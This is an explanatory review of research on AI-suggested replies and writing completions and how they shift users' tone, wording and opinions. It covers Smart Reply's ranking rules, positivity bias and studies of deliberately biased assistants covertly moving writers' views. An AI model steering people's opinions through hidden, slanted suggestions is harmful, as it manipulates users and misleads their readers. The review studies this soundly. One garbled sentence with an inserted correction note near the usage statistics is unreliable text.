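# Do AI-suggested responses shift what users say, decide and believe?

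## How AI suggests text, and what counts as influence

AI-suggested responses are pieces of text that email, messaging and writing software offers people to send or insert as their own. The software uses a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue based on very large amounts of human writing. Phone keyboards have long suggested the next word, and current products also suggest whole sentences, replies and letters. Recipients usually can't tell when someone has used a suggestion. Researchers in communication and human-computer interaction have therefore studied whether suggestions change what people write and decide, and whether those changes affect what they believe.

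### Three forms of suggestion

A smart reply is a short, complete answer to a message, offered by the software as a button to tap. In a typical example from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) in 2020, an email proposes a meeting time, and Gmail might offer "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!".

An inline completion is text that an AI suggests at the cursor while a person writes. For example, someone types "Thanks for the report, I'll" and pauses, and "take a look and get back to you by Friday" appears in grey. The writer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) consider inline completion the most common way AI suggestions enter writing today. In their experiments, the editor showed a suggestion after the writer had paused for about two seconds.

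An AI draft is a paragraph or whole message that a model writes from the user's notes, stance or text, for the user to edit and approve. For example, a tenant might type "boiler broken again, second time this month, need it fixed by Friday" and get back a courteous email to the landlord.

The forms differ in how much the user has decided beforehand. The tenant already knows what she wants to say and mostly needs help wording it. Someone looking at three reply buttons may not have decided anything yet, and each button offers an answer as well as the words for it.

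Products increasingly let the user tap a button, as with a smart reply, and receive something much closer to an AI draft. Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) introduced longer replies that take in the whole email thread. The user can preview a reply, then edit it or send it at once. Google's later announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, gives the example of an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie. One click produces a draft answer in the user's own "tone and style". According to a Google help page, these Suggested Replies can also include details such as flight times from the user's emails and files.

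### How many people use them

Google says Gmail has 3 billion users and has announced Suggested Replies and its drafting tool, Help me write, for everyone at no cost. That figure is a generous upper limit on how many people can use them. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, both features are available only in the US for personal accounts without a paid plan, and Suggested Replies work only in English.

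Surveys find that only a minority of Americans deliberately use AI to write, though the share is still growing. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, 54% said they never use AI tools to help them write, and 16% said they do so at least weekly. One in five had used AI to write an email to someone. Among people who write with AI, 22% had let it produce entire documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% had sent such texts without editing. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share who never use it fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51%, while weekly users rose from 12% to 17%. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* gives a much higher figure, 45%, for people who use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or posts. That figure includes people who only edit with AI, however, and it is unclear whether it refers to all adults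 or only to those who use AI.

AI use is heavier at work. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 51% used it for writing and editing, the most common purpose, which amounts to about a quarter of the workforce. By August, Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put overall use at 53% and daily use at 16%. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarising a 2025 study of ChatGPT messages, noted that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and that about two-thirds of those involved editing, critiquing or summarising existing text.

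Researchers can also look for signs of AI in the text itself. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection model over English-language webpages for the Pew Research Center. Of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The same tool flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false positives can explain little of the rise. According to Pew's methodology, the archive holds only publicly accessible pages, so it leaves out private email and chat, where most smart replies go.

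I know of no public count of exposure missing from this list would be convenient, but the surveys do not supply one either.

[Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which came out garbled. The next paragraph replaces it.]

None of these figures measures how often people see a suggestion they did not ask for. Someone who taps "Sounds good!" in Gmail may well answer "never" when a pollster asks about AI writing tools, so the surveys probably understate how often people encounter these suggestions. People write enough messages that they could see them often. YouGov found in August 2025 that 74% of Americans write text messages daily and 67% write emails at least weekly.

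### How a model ranks what to suggest

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Stock phrases such as "Sounds good" get relatively high probabilities because they have few tokens and because "good" is nearly certain after "Sounds".

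Developers then adjust this ranking. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its original version.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this step favours the familiar because the raters do. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both answers equally correct, and checked whether the overall helpfulness ratings still leaned towards the answer that an unadjusted model found more probable. They did. The weight on typicality, α, came out at 0.57 with one model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no such taste. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting,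 the trained model's probabilities follow this rule:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them to add up to 100% widens the gaps between them. So among answers of equal quality, the most typical ones become even more likely.

Suppose a colleague writes, "We're moving the team dinner to Thursday. Does that still work for you?" The table lists four candidate replies, all assumed to be equally good answers. Their probabilities and the γ value of 2 are invented.

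| Candidate reply | Before rating | After rating | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds good, see you then! | 40% | 53% | Yes |
| Thursday works for me! | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Let me check and get back to you. | 20% | 13% | Yes |
| I'd rather skip it, I'm worn out. | 10% | 3% | No |

If the software has room for three buttons, the user sees two ways of accepting and one of stalling. The refusal would not have been shown even before the ratings. The ratings matter more when the software draws a single draft at random in proportion to the probabilities, because they reduce the refusal's chance of appearing from one in ten to one in thirty. Real products add their own rules, so the table shows a tendency rather than how any actual product behaves. Gmail's original Smart Reply, for example, had rules to stop all three buttons from meaning the same thing.

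Suggested text is agreeable partly because typical text often is. The stock answer to an invitation, for example, is a friendly yes. The reward model may be another source. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the features it studied, including flattery, had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained preference models' preferences and −0.12 with human ones. The models therefore rewarded features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

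Models do not always lean towards the positive. In one task of *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), nearly every model overwhelmingly picked a positively framed option over one framed as a "10% failure rate". But when the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", the models tended to prefer "Maybe". This is weak evidence about what suggestion tools produce, because picking from a list is quite different from writing a reply.

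Personalisation may make suggestions less generic by basing them on what is typical of the user instead of what is typical of everyone. Google describes its Suggested Replies this way, but that describes what the feature is meant to do, and a suggestion can match a user's tone without matching the answer they would have given.

### Four things that can change

Suppose a resident's neighbour writes, "The council wants to close Mill Street to cars. Will you come to the meeting and back it?" Without a suggested reply, she would have said that she was undecided and might come. Her phone suggests "Count me in!" and she taps it.

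Her wording has changed, as a comparison of the two texts would show. Her expressed opinion, the view readers think her text conveys, has also changed, and the neighbour now thinks she is a supporter. Her decision is separate, since she may go to the meeting because she said she would, or stay at home. Her held opinion is the view she would report privately, and she may still be undecided about Mill Street. Researchers usually measure held opinion with a survey after the writing.

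A change in what people say need not change what they decide or believe. People send cheerful messages without becoming more cheerful, and they sign things they only half agree with. Evidence that suggestions make emails more positive is therefore not evidence that they change beliefs. A study that finds no change in beliefs may still find that suggestions changed what people wrote. A town council, for example, could be receiving letters that don't quite reflect its residents' views.

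### Exposure, acceptance and the missing comparison

Exposure means having seen a suggestion, whether or not the person used it. Acceptance means putting the suggested text into one's own message or essay. Software companies can easily log acceptance, but it can overstate or understate influence. Someone who taps "Thursday works for me!" when she was about to type those words has accepted a suggestion that only saved her typing. Someone who reads and rejects a suggested argument about teenagers and social media, then writes her own paragraph about teenagers, may still have taken her topic from the suggestion.

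Bhat and colleagues found signs of the second pattern. They interviewed 19 people about replays of their own writing sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions with an inline assistant. Exposure to suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers controlled for text the writers had directly accepted. The interviewees felt in full control because they could always edit the result. The correlation alone doesn't show that the suggestions changed what people wrote, because the assistant based them on what the writer had already typed. A writer already planning to write about teenagers would tend to get suggestions about teenagers.

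People who accept a suggestion might have said the same thing without it, so influence here means the difference between what a person wrote, decided or thought with the suggestion and what the same person would have without it. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, raised this point about Gmail's upbeat suggested replies, telling Stanford HAI that perhaps "it's what people would have said anyway, but we don't know".

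Nobody can observe how the same person would reply both with and without suggestions at the same moment, so experimenters randomly assign people to one condition or the other and compare the group averages. Suppose 100 people receive the message about the team dinner with reply buttons, and 80 agree to Thursday, 60 of them by tapping a button. In a similar group without buttons, 74 agree. The estimated influence on the decision is 6 people in 100, far fewer than the 60 who tapped a button. The 6 is a net figure, so the buttons might have moved 10 people to yes and 4 to no.

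The measured effect also depends on what the assistant is compared with. A study can compare an opinionated assistant, one that experimenters have instructed to favour one side of an issue, with either no assistant or one that favours the opposite side. If each assistant shifts writers toward its own side, comparing the two will show a larger effect for the same tool.

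## Three views of what suggestions do to people

Researchers largely agree that suggestions change some of what people write, but they disagree about what this does to people. Some argue that suggestions steer writers without their noticing, and others that suggestions help writers say what they already mean. Still others worry that even a small or welcome nudge matters when millions of people receive it. A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, argues both that suggestions steer individuals and that the combined effect could swing an election.

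### Steering without noticing

Naaman and his colleagues, including Maurice Jakesch and Sterling Williams-Ceci, start from the finding that people tend to choose the most convenient option. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) apply this to opinions, arguing that language technology may change what people think by "making it easy to express certain views but not others". They call this latent persuasion.

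Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from a later experiment, in which the group deliberately biased the assistant. When a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view,", the assistant suggested finishing the sentence by saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

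Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion may not involve a persuader with a message and an audience in mind. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can favor one side by accident, that the bias can vary between users and products, and that even the developers may not know about it.

The group had reason to expect AI suggestions to affect people's beliefs. Williams-Ceci told Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that older psychology research had shown that getting people to write differently can change how they think. This could happen in several ways. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust their stated attitude to match. They may work out what they think from what they wrote, as an onlooker would. Or the arguments they have just written may come to mind more easily.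 The group did not design its experiments to tell these explanations apart. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which found that arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they hear from someone else. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence about loneliness and then adds a story about her cousin is partly persuading herself.

This influence need not feel like pressure. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) quotes Naaman as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". It feels to him like expressing his own thoughts with some help. He now writes down his thoughts before using AI, so that he at least knows where the idea came from.

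The experiments partly support the group. People who wrote with a biased assistant afterwards reported opinions closer to its side than people who wrote alone, and most of them considered its suggestions balanced. But the researchers had planted the bias, and in the 2023 study they made it strong to see what such a tool could do. In discussing possible harm to their participants, Jakesch and colleagues described the shift as probably temporary and no greater than the ordinary effect of advertising. They also noted that the participants used the assistant only once, while real users write with one regularly. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Naaman called planted bias "a very plausible scenario", and Waldron reported in 2023 that some organisations were already planning a more conservative alternative to ChatGPT.

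### Helping people say what they mean

A writer who is shown a suggestion can still write whatever she wants, because she can ignore the suggestion, delete it or change it. People also seem to be somewhat selective. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants accepted more from an assistant that shared their likely opinion, and about a quarter of those with an assistant accepted nothing. Many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they considered whether they agreed with a suggestion and kept it if they did.

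*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that writers preferred an AI paragraph to the one they had already written in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases said that it reflected their opinion better. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's draft because it says what she means is still expressing her own opinion. There seems to be no reason to hold a tenant who uses AI to write to her landlord to a stricter standard.

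Some designers build assistants to improve how people talk without changing their opinions. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people and paired supporters of US gun regulation with opponents in online chats. In randomly selected chats, one person regularly saw three AI rewordings of the message they were about to send. The rewordings repeated the other person's point to show understanding, acknowledged that people could legitimately disagree, or made the message more polite. That person could send one of the rewordings, edit it or keep the original.

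Users accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 rewordings. The tool improved the tone of the conversations and made people, particularly the partners of those who used it, more willing to respect their opponents' views. As the team had predicted, it did not shift people's positions on gun policy. Argyle and colleagues present this as a way to use AI "without pushing a particular political or social agenda".

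The result counts against the idea that every suggestion changes the writer's beliefs. However, this assistant took no side in the argument, so it did not push beliefs in any particular direction. Tone is also not always easy to separate from content. One acknowledging phrase was "I can see you care a lot about this issue". A writer who thought their partner was merely being stubborn would, by sending it, be saying something new that they might not believe.

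The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, gives a more qualified defence. He draws on the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who thought people should save their limited mental effort for what matters. On this view, an assistant that deals with a dentist's appointment leaves more attention for a letter to an old friend. Danaher takes seriously the writer Nicholas Carr's objection that people who hand over easy thinking may lose the ability to do hard thinking. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability would be widespread and the practical benefit is slight. By this standard, using an assistant to confirm a team dinner is clearly fine, but using one for a best man's speech is more doubtful, because having someone else write it seems disrespectful even if the speech is better.

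### The same nudge for millions of people

Röttger and colleagues argue that AI's changes to a text can be a concern even when the writer likes them. When writers dislike the changes, the concern is their own agency, but changes they welcome spread and become a collective concern. For example, if AI makes every job applicant sound knowledgeable and confident, employers can learn less from a letter, even though each applicant has a reason to use AI. Röttger and colleagues suggest that employers may already be relying less on written applications for this reason. They also doubt that developers will do much about such changes, because users like some of the qualities that cause the problem.

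A nudge too small to matter to one person can still matter to a group. Suppose a million people write letters about a policy, and random influences, such as a bad night's sleep or something on the radio, typically push each letter about 10 points up or down on a 100-point scale of support. These pushes mostly cancel out, so they typically move the average by about 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If everyone's assistant also adds one point of support, nobody reading a single letter would notice, but the average rises by one point, a hundred times the typical effect of the random influences on the average.

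Naaman applies this reasoning to elections. He told Science News that to flip one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is about 0.3% of an electorate of seven million, and if they all switched sides, the margin would change by 40,000 votes. But his team measured survey answers, and a vote is harder to change than an answer on a five-point scale.

The effects could also reinforce themselves. Jakesch and colleagues note that other people read what users write with a model, and that some of this text may become training data for later models, which could then lean further in the same direction.

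All this depends on suggestions influencing people in a similar direction. If competing assistants lean in opposite directions, their effects on the average could cancel out, although each group of users would still move. Personalised suggestions might also weaken the shared influence. So far, some evidence suggests that different products have similar effects. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three companies and found no case in which two models significantly changed readers' impressions of writers in opposite directions.

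Nor does the collective worry require anyone's beliefs to change, since letters that overstate residents' support can mislead a council either way.

### The comparison with the press

People had similar worries about newspapers long before AI. Research on agenda-setting found that when news organisations make an issue prominent, the public comes to see it as important. Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may not manage to tell people what to think, but it is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

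Bhat and colleagues think suggestions can work in much the same way. The writers in their study accepted ideas they agreed with, but they could only judge the ideas they were shown. One participant already shared the assistant's low opinion of social media, but would probably have given a different reason for it without the suggestions.

Accepting only suggestions they agree with may not protect people, because most people agree with many more things than they would think to say. A resident might believe that closing Mill Street would make it quieter but hurt the bakery. If she cares most about the bakery but her software suggests only sentences about noise, she could agree with every word of her letter and still leave the bakery out.

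The comparison has limits. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so critics can complain about it. Suggestions appear privately and disappear when the writer carries on typing. They also depend on what she has already typed. By then she has usually chosen the issue, and the software affects only which aspects of it she mentions.

The evidence also has a gap, because Bhat and colleagues counted the topics in people's essays, whereas agenda-setting research is about what people consider important. Someone who mentions addiction in an essay on social media may not be any more worried about addiction afterwards. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal and that its strongest implications are for opinionated assistants. But the comparison with agenda-setting may understate what suggestions do, because Naaman's group believes that suggestions can also affect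 what people think, a power Cohen doubted the press had.

### When a default wrongs someone

Philosophers have already had much of this argument about nudges, which are deliberate, subtle influences on a choice that leave every option open, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. One common nudge is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Suggestions are not quite defaults, because a person who ignores a reply button sends nothing. But a finished draft with a Send button beneath it comes close, and one writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described suggestions as "more like a default".

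Defenders of nudges argue that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear about survival. Danaher similarly points out that people's beliefs are never entirely of their own making, with or without AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good reply to the argument from unavoidable framing. A man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Likewise, some suggestion has to come first in a list, but that doesn't entitle a company to choose the one that suits its advertisers. The argument is weaker still for writing software, because an email program can leave the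 text box empty, whereas a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

Philosophers don't agree on what counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits Naaman's description of co-writing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative too, though they are obvious. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which for some of them includes drawing too much attention to something less relevant. That would cover the resident whose software only mentions noise, if somebody had set it up that way. Definitions based on pressure hardly apply, because nobody pressures a user who ignores a reply button.

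Many of the definitions require someone to intend the influence. A company that tells its assistant to favour its own products would meet this condition. A company whose model is biased because of its training data would not, at least until it found out and decided to leave the bias in place. Accidental influence can still do harm, and the company may still have a duty to look for it.

The freedom to edit is only a partial defence. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that nudged people may reason well, and that designers can exploit this by relying on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. The resident may have good reasons for accepting each sentence about noise and still write the letter that someone else wanted.

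Danaher uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy: a person needs a rationale she can understand, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He thinks assistants may help with options by reducing an overwhelming number to a manageable few. That argument works better for choosing a film than for answering a friend, where having too many possible answers is rarely the problem. Danaher finds freedom from manipulation the hardest condition to meet. Software can keep adjusting what it offers based on a person's past behavior, which the regulatory theorist Karen Yeung calls hypernudging.

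On these arguments, the clearest wrong occurs when someone slants the suggestions for their own benefit, the writer can't easily discover the slant, and her readers want her own opinion. The tool Argyle and colleagues built is much easier to defend, because it offered several rewordings, let users keep their original message and didn't promote a position on guns. But a suggestion can be fair to the writer and still mislead her readers, and she can't consent on their behalf.

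### What the evidence has to decide

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that experiments can check, such as whether suggestions change tone or substance. Turning "No" into "Sorry, I can't make it" doesn't change the answer. The case for seeing suggestions as help is strong if they mostly make changes like this, and much weaker if they turn refusals into maybes.

Another question is whether suggestions affect only the text or also people's beliefs. The claim that suggestions change the writer needs evidence about the writer's opinions, while the texts alone could be enough to support the claim that suggestions distort public debate.

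In experiments with opinionated assistants, researchers plant the bias. The results show what a company or government could do if it tried, but they can't show how much widely available assistants influence people without being instructed to take a side.

Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term changes, and Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether they last for weeks or months, or whether repeated use adds to them. A change of mind that fades within hours matters little to the writer, but she may already have sent a letter that reflects it.

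Finally, people may not notice the influence, and noticing it may not help them resist it. If manipulation is hidden influence, telling people about the bias should make the practice more acceptable, but warning participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

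## Do suggested replies change tone and relationships?

The engineers who built Gmail's first smart replies noticed that their model ranked acceptances far above refusals, so they wrote a rule to correct for it. Researchers have since tested whether upbeat suggestions make people write more positively, and whether this changes how recipients see the sender.

### How Smart Reply came to offer a refusal

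*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system Google put into Inbox by Gmail, an email app it has since closed. For each incoming email, a small neural network estimated how likely the user was to answer from a phone. It let about 11% of messages through and screened out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. A language model then scored replies from a fixed list, compiled from the sentences people wrote most often. The team needed the list because Google wouldn't want to suggest some common replies, such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone".

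A reply's score was its probability given the email, with a penalty for replies that would suit almost any email. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the penalty pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten. The new top ten were all acceptances, such as "Yes, I'll be there" and "Yeah, I'll be there".

The team had grouped the replies by intent, such as confirming or declining, to avoid showing three versions of the same answer. The software went down the ranking and skipped any reply whose intent it had already used. Refusals usually scored so low that the user could still have no way to decline, so the team added another rule. If at least one of the top two replies was clearly affirmative and none of the top three was negative, the software searched the negative replies separately and put the best one in third place. A similar rule added a positive reply when all the others were negative. The user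 invited to the meeting saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

Kannan and colleagues wanted to give users "a real choice". They thought their model favored positive replies because email does, since people may accept more often than they refuse and may refuse less directly. Positivity bias is the tendency of suggested text to be more positive than what people write unaided, so a model that suggested yes exactly as often as people say it would not have this bias. But ranking exaggerates the tendency toward positive replies. In the team dinner example, a refusal with a 10% probability was not suggested at all.

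Even with the rule, the user got two ways to accept and one to refuse. "What time?" had been among the ten most likely replies before the penalty, but it wasn't offered. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, which usually held the reply that differed from the others. People may also favour whatever comes first, so we can't tell from these shares how many wanted to refuse. Variety also increased use of the suggestions. When the engineers switched off the rules for it, people tapped suggestions about 7.5% less often.

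*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes the next version, which kept the rule about negative replies. Gmail's smart replies have since become the longer Suggested Replies. Fortune (2026) reports that the software analyses a user's past emails to learn their greetings, their sign-offs and "what's going on in your life". Google may also personalize the short replies in its texting app. *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports unfinished code for suggestions that match the tone of a chat, though the feature may never ship.

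### Positive suggestions and positive reviews

Training a model on equal amounts of positive and negative text may not remove positivity bias from its suggestions. In 2018, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tested this approach in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*. Restaurant reviews on Yelp average about 3.6 stars out of 5, so they trained a phone keyboard's phrase suggestions on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. They then simulated retyping existing reviews, stopped partway and compared a suggested phrase with what the reviewer had written next. At the start of sentences, raters judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases.

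The researchers weren't sure why the bias persisted. One possibility is that even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me". Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias, probably because one word often carries little tone. If so, the bias matters more now that products suggest whole messages.

They then tested whether the tone of suggestions affects what people write. Each of 38 participants reviewed four restaurants they had visited, ideally two they had liked and two they hadn't. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for half the reviews and negative phrases for the rest. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time, not a hint about what to write.

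Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, a gap about three-quarters the size of that associated with an extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, so the writers seem to have praised more without criticising less. The suggestions did not clearly change their opinions of the restaurants. After writing, they raised their star ratings by an average of 0.27 with positive suggestions and 0.1 with negative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 38 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

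Nobody in the experiment wrote without suggestions, and even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. The results therefore show that the tone of suggestions affects the tone of reviews, but they don't show how much an ordinary keyboard's suggestions change what people write.

Participants commented more favourably on the positive suggestions, although one felt that "the predictions were guiding my writing". A company that kept whichever suggestions its users liked best could unintentionally introduce a positivity bias.

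### What happens to the other person

Unlike most reviews, a reply goes to someone who may form an opinion of the sender. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021) gave Google's smart replies to pairs of people doing a task in which one described something for the other to identify. They again found a positivity bias in the suggested language, along with mixed, preliminary evidence that smart replies could make people like their partners less.

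Two larger experiments by an overlapping team suggest the opposite. The first, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), paired up 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree on three changes the site should make to deal with unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided for each person whether to show Google's smart replies, and participants did not know whether their partner had them. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute.

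People who tap many smart replies may differ from people who tap few, so comparing the two groups could mislead. The researchers instead relied on the random assignment, using a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of use = (difference in ratings between partners with and without the buttons) ÷ (difference in the share of their messages that were smart replies)

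Suppose people rate partners who have the smart-reply buttons 2 points higher than partners who don't, and the share of smart replies in those partners' messages is 14 percentage points higher. Dividing 2 by 0.14 gives an estimated rating increase of about 14 points for a partner who goes from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies.

The estimated effect on cooperation was 15.66, so a partner who sent one smart reply in every seven messages would score about 2 points higher on a scale built from seven questions, each answered from 1 to 7. Smart replies also increased affiliation, a measure of how warm and friendly people found their partner, but did not affect how dominant the partner seemed. These estimates are imprecise. A standard calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of about 3 to 29 for the effect on cooperation. The method also assumes that the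 smart-reply buttons affected the other person only through the smart replies sent. If seeing the suggestions also changed what people typed, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the replies they tapped.

Hohenstein and colleagues conclude that having smart replies available didn't change the tone of the messages people wrote themselves, but their results don't settle the question. Having them available made a person's messages 0.026 more positive on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers excluded the smart replies themselves, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was still 0.019, about three-quarters of its original size.

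The change in tone also seems to have spread. When one person used more smart replies, the other wrote more positively, even in messages they typed themselves. This may be why partners got on better, since people tend to respond warmly when others are warm to them.

The second experiment varied the tone of the suggestions. Another 291 pairs had the same discussion with either Google's smart replies, only positive suggestions such as "I can't agree more", only negative suggestions such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none.

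A preprint of the paper, by Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021), reported that Google's replies made conversations more positive than having none. The published version withdrew that claim, so citing the preprint for it means relying on an outdated result. There is good evidence that smart replies themselves lean positive, but the evidence that they make whole conversations more positive is much weaker and comes mainly from the small effect in the first experiment.

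The discussion topic may also have made the suggested replies look better than they would in other conversations. Crowdworkers discussing how their employer mistreats crowdworkers are mostly on the same side, so "I agree" is usually a safe reply.

### Suggested replies in a group

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested suggestions among people with more to disagree about. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a simulated discussion site. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools. One tool suggested replies that agreed with a comment, disagreed with it or stayed neutral.

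Of the 1,197 suggestions people selected, 48.6% agreed, 30.0% were neutral and 21.4% disagreed. The share that agreed was 43.3% on cats and dogs and 51.3% on politics. The software offered every stance, so users were at least partly responsible for the lean towards agreement. Gmail's engineers may have been right that people prefer to be agreeable in writing. But the percentages don't show whether these people agreed more often than they would have without suggestions.

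Members of groups with suggested replies gave each other more "Love" reactions than members of groups without AI, but also more "Dislike" reactions. They rated the replies they received slightly higher, although the evidence for this was weak. The other three tools, which included a chatbot and feedback on drafts, all led to lower ratings.

Møller and colleagues also warn that AI can lower the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among people who aren't using it. This is roughly the opposite of the result with the crowdworkers, whose partners became warmer. The simplest explanation is that friendly stock phrases help two people finish a task but make a five-person discussion of universal basic income dull. Neither experiment tested this directly.

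### The cost of seeming to use AI

After their conversations, the crowdworkers guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. Those who suspected more use found their partner less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant, even after Hohenstein and colleagues accounted for how many smart replies the partner had actually sent. The smart replies themselves, however, improved people's impressions of their partners.

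These findings are compatible because people were bad at guessing whether their partners used suggested replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. The experiment also did not randomly assign suspicion, so dislike may have caused it. For example, someone who already found her partner curt might have concluded that a machine was writing the messages.

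People who type everything themselves are also suspected of using AI. In Møller and colleagues' control groups, where the site offered no AI, participants still thought that 13.8% of the others were using it, compared with 43.6% when suggested replies were available. If suspicion harms relationships, the spread of these tools could harm people who never use them.

How much AI help harms the sender's image probably depends on the message. In the experiments in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of a message. The researchers expected the label to make thanks and apologies seem less warm, but not boasts or accusations. They conclude that readers treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, similarly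 attributes the negative reaction less to AI than to the impression that the sender has outsourced personal effort.

An apology matters partly because the person apologizing took the trouble to work out what they did wrong. People don't expect much effort in a reply confirming Thursday's dinner, so the recipient is unlikely to think much less of the sender for tapping "Sounds good!", even after guessing that an AI suggested it.

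### Why tone moved and views on guns did not

The gun-policy experiment by Argyle and colleagues is a harder test because everyone was talking to someone they disagreed with. When the assistant offered a user at least one rewording, the user's partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher and was 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views. In chats long enough for four rounds of rewordings, the gain in respect was about 6 points. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, so the larger figure holds only if the tool didn't affect who stayed.

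People who received the suggested rewordings did not find the conversation better, but they became about as respectful of opponents as their partners did. The partners enjoyed the chat more, probably because they were the ones being thanked, acknowledged and understood.

The researchers compared 899 original messages with the AI rewordings people sent instead. The rewordings contained more positive emotion, agreement, acknowledgement and hedging, but the topics stayed the same. Participants' views on gun regulation moved slightly during the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it.

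The assistant took no side, which explains much of this. Someone who opposes stricter gun laws and accepts a rewording sends a politer message against them, but the rewording gives her no new reason to reconsider her view.

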